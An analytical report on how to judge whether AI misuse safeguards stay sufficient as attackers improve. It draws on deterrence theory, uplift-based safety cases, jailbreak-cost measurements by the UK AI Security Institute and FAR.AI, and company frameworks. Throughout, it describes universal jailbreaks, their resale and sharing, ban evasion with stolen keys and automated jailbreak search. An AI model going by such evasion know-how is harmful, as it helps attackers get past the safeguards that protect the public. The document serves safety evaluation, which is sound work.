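The model has one rational attacker who observes the defence before acting. Real attackers have to guess how quickly a company finds and repairs holes, and they can guess wrong. Similarly, in Powell's model of states, crises occur only when the two sides are unsure which has more resolve. An attacker who underestimates a safeguard may attack even though the condition holds, and one who overestimates it may leave a weak safeguard alone. Some attackers do not seek profit. Majumdar and Chavan chose their parameters for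 illustration and left a repeated game, in which each side learns about the other, for later work. The 3.3 months in the example illustrates how growth uses up a margin and is not a forecast of how long any real safeguard will last.

The assumption that matters most for misuse is that an attacker gains more benefit each month a hole stays open. This fits a criminal who can run scams until the hole is fixed, but someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions gets the whole benefit at once. If that benefit is worth B, the same steps give m ≥ B × r / c, which no longer includes the repair rate. Fixing the hole a day after this person uses it does nothing to deter them, so the defender has to find it before they do.

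### Denial with little punishment

The usual penalty for misusing an AI model is losing access to it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all its policies. Users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700 of them. OpenAI also banned Russian accounts that it found running a covert influence campaign, according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the measures open to a provider as warnings, access restrictions and account bans. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says bans are meant to "cut off access to Claude", which makes them a form of denial, even if they feel like punishment to the people who lose their accounts.

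Banned users often regain access quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models from countries it does not serve, and found that the operator had regained access within days. In another case the company banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese firm Alibaba, which was using them to copy Claude's abilities. The traffic quickly moved to another pool of accounts.

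Denial has an advantage over deterrence by threat, because a filter blocks a request whether or not the user expects it to. A nuclear threat has to be believed, and Powell describes credibility as the basic problem of nuclear deterrence, since carrying out the threat could destroy the state that made it. Pakistan had a version of this problem when trying to deter limited Indian attacks.

On balance, though, the lack of punishment makes the shifting-threshold problem worse. Retaliation can threaten a loss many times greater than anything the attacker hopes to gain, which is why Bundy could treat movements in the threshold as unimportant. A safeguard can only make an attempt take more time, effort or money. That is seldom far more than a determined attacker will accept, so a few years of progress would usually matter. An attacker whose nuclear first strike fails is also unlikely to get another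 attempt, whereas someone blocked by a filter can usually try again and has learned something from the failure.

Good denial may slow the growth in attackers' skill, which would partly make up for this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who decides how much to invest in capability. Stronger prevention reduces the harm a given capability can do, and so the return on acquiring it. In the model the two effects are equal, so prevention that halves the harm from each unit of capability also halves the capability the attacker builds, and expected harm falls to a quarter.

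Much of this may not carry over to AI misuse. In the model, the attacker improves only through its own investment. People who attack AI safeguards also benefit from general-purpose AI tools, which companies would keep improving even if no one attacked safeguards. A strong filter may deter a criminal group from hiring a specialist to evade it, but it will not slow the development of coding agents.

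### Many attackers with different limits

A nuclear planner usually has one main adversary, whom deterrence either stops or doesn't, while an AI company faces a whole population of attackers. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on using deception to defend computer networks, separates attackers by how much they value the target. Modest costs or doubts about whether the stolen material is genuine can put off opportunists and automated mass attackers. An attacker on a mission may place practically unlimited value on the target, in which case no affordable defence can make the attack too expensive. Deception is still useful for delaying such an attacker and gathering intelligence.

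In an invented population of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 would give up at a cost of $500, 90 at $4,000, nine at $15,000 and one at $100,000. A safeguard that costs $20,000 to evade stops all but one. If better tools halve that cost to $10,000, ten attackers can get through. After two more halvings, to $2,500, a hundred can, and the safeguard still stops the other 900. A single margin for the whole population would hide most of this, including the fact that the safeguard failed against one attacker from the start.

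For many kinds of misuse, gradual failure is less of a problem because it gives some warning. A company that sees a few more successful scams each month can respond before the rest arrive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, aims to make hostile actions against American AI companies and their technology less frequent and less severe. It treats partial success as worth having, without expecting perfect deterrence. This attitude makes little sense when one successful attack could start a pandemic. In that case the safeguard has to stop the most determined capable attacker, and deterring the 900 who gave up early is not enough.

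The most dangerous attackers are also hard to identify from the outside. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Technical skill was a weak guide, correlating at only 0.28 with the rest of the score. The number of attack techniques an actor used was about as weak, at 0.27. A company that tests its safeguard against experts and assumes that everyone else is harmless could therefore miss much of the risk.

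The mix of attackers also changed during the study. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase, and they chose accounts for which they had detailed evidence, so the figures may not describe attackers in general. But they also saw less skilled actors asking for help with live operations inside victims' networks. If that trend is real, a safeguard's margin against earlier typical attackers no longer applies to current ones.

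### Repair in days

Safeguards' largest advantage over arsenals is that they can be repaired quickly, although open-weight models do not share this advantage. Britain needed about a decade to counter the Moscow interceptors. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a company can change an input or output filter without retraining its model. A simple change may take only days. A safeguard therefore needs enough margin to last until the next patch, while a minimum nuclear force needs enough to last through a long development programme. A margin that would be reckless for a state might be adequate for a company.

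Quick repair also limits the harm from attacks that it fails to deter. In one numerical example, Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender that could spend money only on finding holes with one that could also pay for faster repair. Both had a 58 per cent chance of a breach, but the expected time under compromise was 0.58 units for the first defender and 0.25 for the second.

Attackers can repair their tools quickly too. Anthropic describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If any had, the agents kept modifying and rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. Each new detection used to give defenders time, but the company warns that a capable attacker may now be able to evade it faster than defenders can produce the next one. The group was evading security software on its victims' computers, not Claude's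 safeguards. There is no obvious reason the same approach would not work against safeguards, and if it did, a patch that used to work for a month might work for only a few days.

As attackers improve, safeguards have to be stronger to be sufficient. A company can considerably reduce this problem by repairing its safeguards quickly, at least for harms that build up over time. To do so, it has to know when a safeguard needs repair and avoid undoing old repairs when it makes new ones.

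### When one success serves many attackers

A universal jailbreak differs from a missile defence because the person who finds it can give it to anyone. When a state finds a way to blunt retaliation, other states generally have to pay for their own defences. Soviet interceptors around Moscow, for example, did nothing to protect Beijing.

In the invented population above, a safeguard that costs $20,000 to evade stops 999 people out of 1,000. The one person who gets through could sell the method for $200, which all the others could afford. That would cut their evasion cost by 99 per cent, even though the company had not weakened the safeguard and the other attackers had not become more skilful or determined. Gradual failure is therefore much less reassuring, because the most capable attacker can set the price of evasion for everyone else.

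Services that sell this kind of access already exist. The platform for virologists served dozens of researchers, none of whom had to work out how to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic found another reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Methods of using models also spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group running largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026, it had seen every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, using the same method, and publicly available software reproduced much of it.

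Sharing has some disadvantages for attackers. A method that a thousand people use produces more traffic for a monitoring team to notice, and the developer can also read a published one, so sellers have a reason to keep their methods secret. If the developer can patch within days, a public jailbreak may cause a severe but brief failure, while one that circulates privately among a few dozen paying customers could last much longer. Sharing still makes the problem worse overall, because a margin that the company measured against an attacker working alone is poor evidence of safety against one who can buy a working method.

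### Breaches that nobody notices

A government knows at once when its nuclear deterrent has failed, but an AI company may never learn that someone has evaded its safeguards. If the company detects no misuse for a month, attackers may not have tried, or they may have succeeded undetected.

Anthropic reports that one politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers. The hacker's traffic was mixed with the customers' own, so any account ban would have fallen on those customers. Another operation used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so none revealed the deception on its own. The virologists' platform used a service that kept no record of what its users wrote. The company eventually caught all of these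 cases, so they probably understate how long a careful attacker can go unnoticed.

Concealment can weaken deterrence more than rising skill does. In the worked example, the defender repaired a breach after about a week, so the product was 8, above the required 6. If the attacker's skill stays the same but breaches last three months because nobody notices them, the repair rate falls from four a month to one every three months, and the product falls to 0.67. The chance of a breach then rises from zero to 67 per cent, higher than after two years of skill doubling every eight months.

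The defender can detect misuse sooner by searching for it before anything has gone visibly wrong. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Such searches are slow, intrude on legitimate users, and work only where the company has kept records. But a safeguard that depends on fast repair needs them, because fixing a vulnerability in two days helps very little if the company takes three months to notice the breach.

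## Defining what counts as a sufficient safeguard

Calling a safeguard sufficient means little unless the developer specifies the attacker, the harm and the chance of a successful attack it would accept for that harm. A filter that takes a specialist a week to evade would stop almost anyone who wants help with a scam email, because the email isn't worth a week of work. It would only slightly delay a group that has set aside a year to build a weapon.

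### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) combine all three in one calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The developer could measure this harm in deaths or dollars a year.

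The calculation covers only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It excludes experts, well-funded groups and states. To justify this, the developer has to show, using capability tests and expert judgement, that the assistant could not push the risk above the limit by helping anyone else.

The calculation starts with a time-cost curve, which gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time on the project. The developer needs one curve for attackers with no AI assistant and another for attackers with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. Experts estimate the first curve and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the second.

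Experts also estimate how long attackers would be willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call this the "willingness to pay" distribution, although they measure it in time. It corresponds to tolerated cost in deterrence, but covers a population of attackers with different limits.

The last input is a curve showing how much time someone must spend getting past the safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. The developer draws it from red-team results and adds time for accounts that attackers would lose to bans. The curve keeps climbing if each request needs a new trick, but a universal jailbreak makes it almost flat after the first success.

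For any scenario, the risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer works out the risk with no assistant and the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference between the two is the uplift.

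A safeguard changes p(t) by delaying the attacker. Someone who makes Q requests a month needs r/Q months to make r requests, plus E(r) months to get them past the safeguard, so

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

In a hypothetical example, an attacker who makes 30 requests a month to an unguarded model takes two months to make 60. If getting past a safeguard takes two more days per request, the same 60 requests take an extra 120 days, or about four months. The attacker then has the same chance of success after six months as they would have had after two months with an unguarded model.

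### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. A harmful project takes 10 months without AI, 2 months with an unguarded model, and 6 months with a model whose safeguard takes 4 months to evade. Of 100 would-be attackers, 30 would spend at least 2 months on the project, 20 at least 3, 7 at least 5, 5 at least 6, and 2 at least 10. Everyone who spends the time required succeeds.

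Without the model, two attackers succeed. An unguarded model would raise that to 30, adding 28. With the safeguard, the project takes six months and only five attackers are willing to spend that long, so the model adds three. Then someone finds a universal jailbreak that takes a month to obtain and works on every request. The project now takes three months and 20 attackers succeed, so the model adds 18, even though the attackers are no more determined and the model is no more capable than before.

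| Situation | Months with the model | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 | 2 | 30 | 28 |
| Safeguard costs 4 months to evade | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Evasion falls to 1 month | 3 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Evasion stays at 4 months, but a better model does the work in 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Evasion stays at 4 months, but attackers will spend twice as long | 6 | 7 | 20 | 13 |

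A developer that accepts up to ten added attackers could call the safeguard sufficient at first and after the model improved, but not after the jailbreak or after the attackers became more patient. A developer that accepts only two could never have called it sufficient.

The example also shows how a more capable model increases the time an attacker is willing to spend on evasion. If an attacker will spend three months in total and the work takes two, one month is left for evasion. A safeguard that takes four months to evade then has a margin of 4. If a better model cuts the work to one month, the same attacker has two months left and the margin falls to 2. The margin falls even if the attacker wants the weapon no more than before, because they can use the time saved on the work to get past the safeguard.

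In the last row, as many attackers succeed as after the jailbreak, but the model is responsible for fewer of those successes because seven attackers would now succeed without it. The uplift definition therefore treats this case as the milder failure, even though the public faces the same 20 attackers. That is reasonable for deciding what to blame on the developer, but someone preparing hospitals for an attack would care more about the total number of successful attackers.

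### What the model holds fixed

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They assume that attackers need at least two weeks to succeed, that the number of attempts a year is fixed, and that each attempt is independent of the others. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time a project takes, that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, and that attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day.

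The fixed number of attempts is the hardest assumption to justify for a safeguard that has to last, because a model that makes a project much easier may attract people who would never have considered it. In the worked example, a second group of 100 would-be attackers with the same limits would raise the number added from three to six, even though no attacker had become more skilful or patient. A developer can allow for this by assuming a high number of attempts from the start, but it then has to guess how popular a form of misuse will become.

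Attempts are not independent either, because one attacker can pass a jailbreak on to others. The calculation partly accounts for this, because the red team can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. A method that is for sale should therefore lower the measured evasion cost for everyone. The calculation would not account for a method that circulates only among people the red team can't reach.

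The approach works best for long projects. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests, since the attacker could finish before the developer reacts, and they leave those harms for future work. The damage from a successful attack also depends on society's defences. Better-defended power stations or hospitals would lower D, so a safeguard could become sufficient without changing. It could also stop being sufficient if those defences weakened.

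### Guessing what attackers will tolerate

One objection is that nobody can observe how much attackers are willing to spend. People who give up on a weapon after three months don't report it, and those the police catch are unlikely to be typical, so the experts who estimate this distribution have hardly any cases to learn from.

Clymer and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but they do discuss uncertainty in general. They call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. Developers can ask experts for estimates and lean towards the pessimistic end. They also warn against too much pessimism, because a developer that keeps "crying wolf" burdens itself for no benefit.

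This reply is fair but limited. Without the model, the developer would still have to guess what attackers will tolerate, but probably wouldn't write the guess down for other people to dispute.

The developer also needs only part of the distribution. In the worked example, a developer that accepts ten added attackers needs to know only whether more than 12 in 100 would spend six months, since two would succeed anyway. The experts estimated five, so they could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the decision. But once evasion takes only one month, the developer needs to know how many would spend three months, and confidence in the six-month estimate doesn't help with that. Each time evasion gets faster, the decision depends on a new part of the curve, with more people in it, so an estimate that was good enough for the original safeguard may be useless for judging the weakened one.

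Deliberately pessimistic estimates also offer less protection than they seem to. Experts can overestimate how long today's attackers will persist, but without a view on how attackers are changing, they can't tell how long that estimate will stay too high. McNamara's planners had the same difficulty estimating how many casualties the Soviets would tolerate, and they chose a number based partly on the cost of extra warheads.

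### Anthropic's "significant obstacles"

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" those abilities, but Anthropic chose not to set a numerical threshold for robustness. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the standard as requiring the company to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way.

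The company avoids giving a number for a reason much like the objection to the uplift model. It says nobody can base an estimate of this risk on solid real-world statistics, because nobody has yet shown that AI helps people build such weapons. It also rejects interpreting its standard as requiring complete protection, or protection against every unlikely route, which it considers out of proportion to the benefit.

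Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes the relevant attackers as individuals or groups with roughly an undergraduate science degree. The company expects them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focuses on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons.

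The standard does not cover harms unrelated to these weapons, jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or single facts that anyone can look up. The company also admits that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little guidance or who take a route to a weapon that it did not study. It considers both less likely than the long projects it planned for, but says it is unsure. Its documents also exclude the most capable state hackers, but this exclusion applies to theft of the model, not to misuse through the ordinary service.

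Anthropic's standard of "significant obstacles" describes how hard a safeguard is to evade, but not how much difficulty an attacker will tolerate. Anthropic says that almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks when it made its commitment, and that it aimed to change this. It could therefore meet its standard by making evasion much harder than it used to be. Red-team results can show whether it has done so, but not whether evasion is hard enough to make a would-be attacker give up.

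The safeguards report gives one figure for how much failure Anthropic would accept. The company expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which could mean nine to 18 days of access over a three-month project. Anthropic argues that attackers need continuing advice and that jailbreaks usually make the answers worse. If so, scattered days of access would be of limited use. But a patient attacker could save questions for those days, and the company concedes that someone might get most of the help in a short burst and carry out the plan later without AI.

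Anthropic considers a private jailbreak less likely to cause harm than a public one. An attacker would have to find it well before all the researchers looking for it, or buy it from a seller whose customers all keep it secret. The company pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which should persuade many sellers to report theirs. The top reward is close to the whole budget of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' calculation, so a single novice could hardly outbid it.

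At a hypothetical price of $2,500 each, a dozen buyers would bring in $30,000, and Anthropic has caught a reseller of access to Claude with more than a dozen customers. The company plans to look for black-market sales and to check whether jailbreaks are worth more than its rewards. Looking for sales is one of the few ways to observe willingness to pay. A sale shows that at least one buyer would pay that price, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have paid more.

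### OpenAI's two definitions of harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the first threshold, High, if it can help novices with a basic technical background make known threats. It reaches the next, Critical, if it can help experts develop new ones, or if it can do the whole job without a person. In cybersecurity, the thresholds depend on what the model can do, regardless of the attacker's skill.

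OpenAI can make three arguments that a safeguard is sufficient: users cannot get the dangerous help at all, monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, or the company gives access only to people it trusts. It needs at least one of these arguments for every plausible known route to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

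OpenAI doesn't specify how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the requirements for High models "super vague" and finds it unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The criticism seems right. OpenAI plans to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and suggests measuring a red team's success against the resources it used, which is close to measuring what an attacker would need to evade the safeguard. But two reasonable reviewers could still disagree about whether a safeguard with a given measurement "sufficiently" minimises the risk.

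In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI later applied the phrase to a much more dangerous model, Astra, which it announced as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using it to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to run whole attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI set no limit on those actors' skill or budget, so this standard is more demanding than one written for novices. It is also harder to test, because a red team can imitate a novice more convincingly than it can imitate the world's best-funded attackers.

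OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient after delaying parts of Astra's development and release. Part of its evidence was a set of jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a considerable improvement in one layer of protection, but the tests don't show how long a determined attacker would need to find a request that Astra accepts, or whether the other layers would then stop it. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, which kept most attackers away from those abilities but didn't make the model harder to fool.

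OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold for harm. It includes incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A safeguard that left a real chance of an attack killing 200 people might meet the definition that starts at thousands of casualties but fail the one that starts at 50. Both definitions apply, because OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The older definition may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising that framework in August.

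### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind also asks for an argument instead of a fixed score. Under the procedure Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February, a model that reaches a critical capability level for misuse needs a safety case. The case must show that the company has reduced severe risks "to an acceptable level", and a corporate governance body reviews it before general release. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

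The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover manipulation, so a safeguard against political propaganda could affect Google DeepMind's decision but not OpenAI's. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes parts of the update but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The word "acceptable" has the same weakness as "sufficiently" because the company that decides what it means also employs the people who want to release the model.

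### Whether the definitions look ahead

A definition can specify the attacker, the harm and the accepted risk but still cover only whether the safeguard is sufficient on the day of the test. The definitions differ considerably on whether it must remain sufficient after that.

| Definition | Attackers | Accepted risk | Attackers' future progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Novices with under $30,000 | Expected harm below a set number | Forecast of risk one month ahead |
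| Anthropic, ASL-3 | People with basic scientific training | Significant obstacles on the likeliest routes | Outside the definition, but the company reviews its case at least yearly |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Novices for known biological and chemical threats; no stated skill limit for cyberattacks | Severe harm "sufficiently" minimised | Known routes to harm only; yearly review of the framework |
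| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Novices for known biological and chemical threats; small organisations for the middle level of cyber risk | "Acceptable" risk with safety margins | A record of foreseeable conditions that would undermine the decision |

Clymer and colleagues require a developer to show that risk will stay below the limit for the next month, which is how long the developer allows itself to fix a problem or restrict access. They chose a month arbitrarily. Because the forecast covers only that period, the developer has to keep renewing it.

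Anthropic predicts that its safeguards will become more robust with each repair, but that jailbreakers will probably learn to beat the new filters. It says the balance between the two "remains to be seen". The company thus acknowledges the shifting-threshold problem, but it does so in its plans for review, not in its test of sufficiency. A safeguard could therefore pass that test by a margin that a year of ordinary progress by attackers would erase.

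OpenAI's newer framework comes closest to treating sufficiency as temporary. When the company accepts a risk, it has to write down the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Safeguards becoming easier to evade is an obvious condition to include. A developer could specify, for example, that the decision no longer stands if a red team with a novice's budget gets through in under a month. OpenAI does not require that level of detail. Its example of a safety margin concerns the model's abilities, where OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold unless the company can rule this out. It offers no equivalent for attackers, such as assuming that they are already somewhat better than the red team.

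## Measuring what a safeguard costs attackers today

A developer can't apply any of these definitions without estimating how hard its safeguard is to evade. Companies usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that this shows whether a company is improving, but not how its safeguards compare with a competitor's. Two public measures allow that comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates how many dollars it takes to find one. Each covers part of the evasion cost, and neither measures how much an attacker would tolerate.

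### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert posing as an attacker needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The expert had to invent a new attack for the later model, but the attack on the earlier one was already public, so part of the difference may be that its developer had left a known weakness open.

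The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so its results differ only in how long the search took. The table shows the original comparison and, below it, two more from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the Institute's testing.

| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, for two leading models six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
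| Developer, for recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of harm, for a single model | About 10 minutes outside biology | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

Open-weight models were also about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The time needed to break a model depends on the type of harm too, and this difference is the easiest to overlook because it occurs within a single model. Some filters cover only one kind of request, and the Institute found a few harmful requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

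A model's general ability doesn't predict these times well. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences.

In April 2026 the Institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six-hour figure is therefore for a version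 that OpenAI has since changed.

Testing of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had a similar result. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, and the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. Neither that search nor the Institute's testing can rule out a remaining quick attack.

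Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", presumably in part because each figure may describe a single search. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour. If one search succeeds after seven hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average search time runs from about two hours to about 280. Several experts working separately on the same safeguard would give a much narrower range.

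### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI replaced the single expert with a large automated search, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, which attackers could combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tested these on 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

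Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues dropped weak variants early. For each model, a variant had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of another 24. They ran the variants that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that domain, and called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them.

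| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly every request, and the large differences between them appeared only under attack. Even when the researchers repeated each request ten times, Grok 4.5 answered only 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none.

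The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, $58 times 63 implies a total of about $3,700. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten slight variations on a single idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first success. Leaving out their correction for near-duplicates, the calculation is roughly

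cost = price per attempt × variants tried before one works × attempts per variant.

For example, if each attempt costs $0.20, one variant in 50 works, and the attacker averages 12 attempts per variant, the expected cost is 0.20 × 50 × 12, or $120. In domains where the random search found a jailbreak, the actual estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who fully tested every variant instead of dropping weak ones early would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

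The four models ranked in the same order however the researchers did the calculation, but the dollar amounts changed considerably. For example, the researchers assume that an attacker tests a promising variant 103 times to be confident it is reliable, but a real attacker might settle for far fewer tests. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what any particular attacker would pay.

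The figures also leave out the attacker's time, the cost of replacing banned accounts and the risk of exposure. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which most attackers would have to build themselves. The figures therefore understate what evasion requires.

A skilled attacker can avoid most of this expense. On Grok 4.5, 6 per cent of the random variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 77 per cent of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 per cent and 46 per cent. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would usually need only one or two tries, so they would spend very little on using the model, and the main barrier would be the years needed to acquire the skill. A dollar figure from random search therefore applies best to an attacker with good tools but little judgement about which attacks will work.

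### What follows from finding nothing

The lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol relies on a statistical rule called the rule of three. If a fraction p of all possible variants works, the chance that N random ones all fail is

(1 − p)^N,

which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 variants in 1,000 work, or one in 334. An attacker searching in the same way would have to try at least 334 variants on average. In an invented example where each variant costs $40 to test, that comes to about $13,400, close to FAR.AI's detailed figure of $14,200.

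When a search finds nothing, the bound depends only on how many variants the researchers tried and what each one cost. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random variants and all had failed, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguard. The study gives the same $14,200 bound wherever the random search found nothing, including for biological misuse of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of those safeguards is hardest to evade.

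The bound applies to attackers' average spending, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. In the invented example, if one variant in 334 works, an attacker has a 26 per cent chance of finding one within the first 100 tries, for $4,000 or less.

The bound is also too low to settle whether the safeguard would stop a well-funded novice. For a novice from Clymer and colleagues who is willing to spend the whole $30,000 budget on evasion, an average cost of at least $14,200 shows only that the margin is at least 0.47. FAR.AI would have needed about 2,100 random failures to show a margin above one, more than twice as many as it had.

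More seriously, the study left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each response to adjust the next attempt. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much to run across so many variants and requests. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

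1,000 failures from FAR.AI's collection set no minimum on what an adaptive attacker would pay, because such an attacker doesn't draw variants at random from that collection. The cost could be above $14,200 or far below it. A far lower cost is a real possibility, since the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

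The two measures can give very different results for the same model, as they did for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tested it in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, with either random or expert-chosen variants. Two months earlier, the Institute's experts had found one for cyber misuse in six hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, that work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. But the Institute also broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before its release, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after the release. A developer who knew only FAR.AI's result could easily have overestimated the safeguards' margin against experts.

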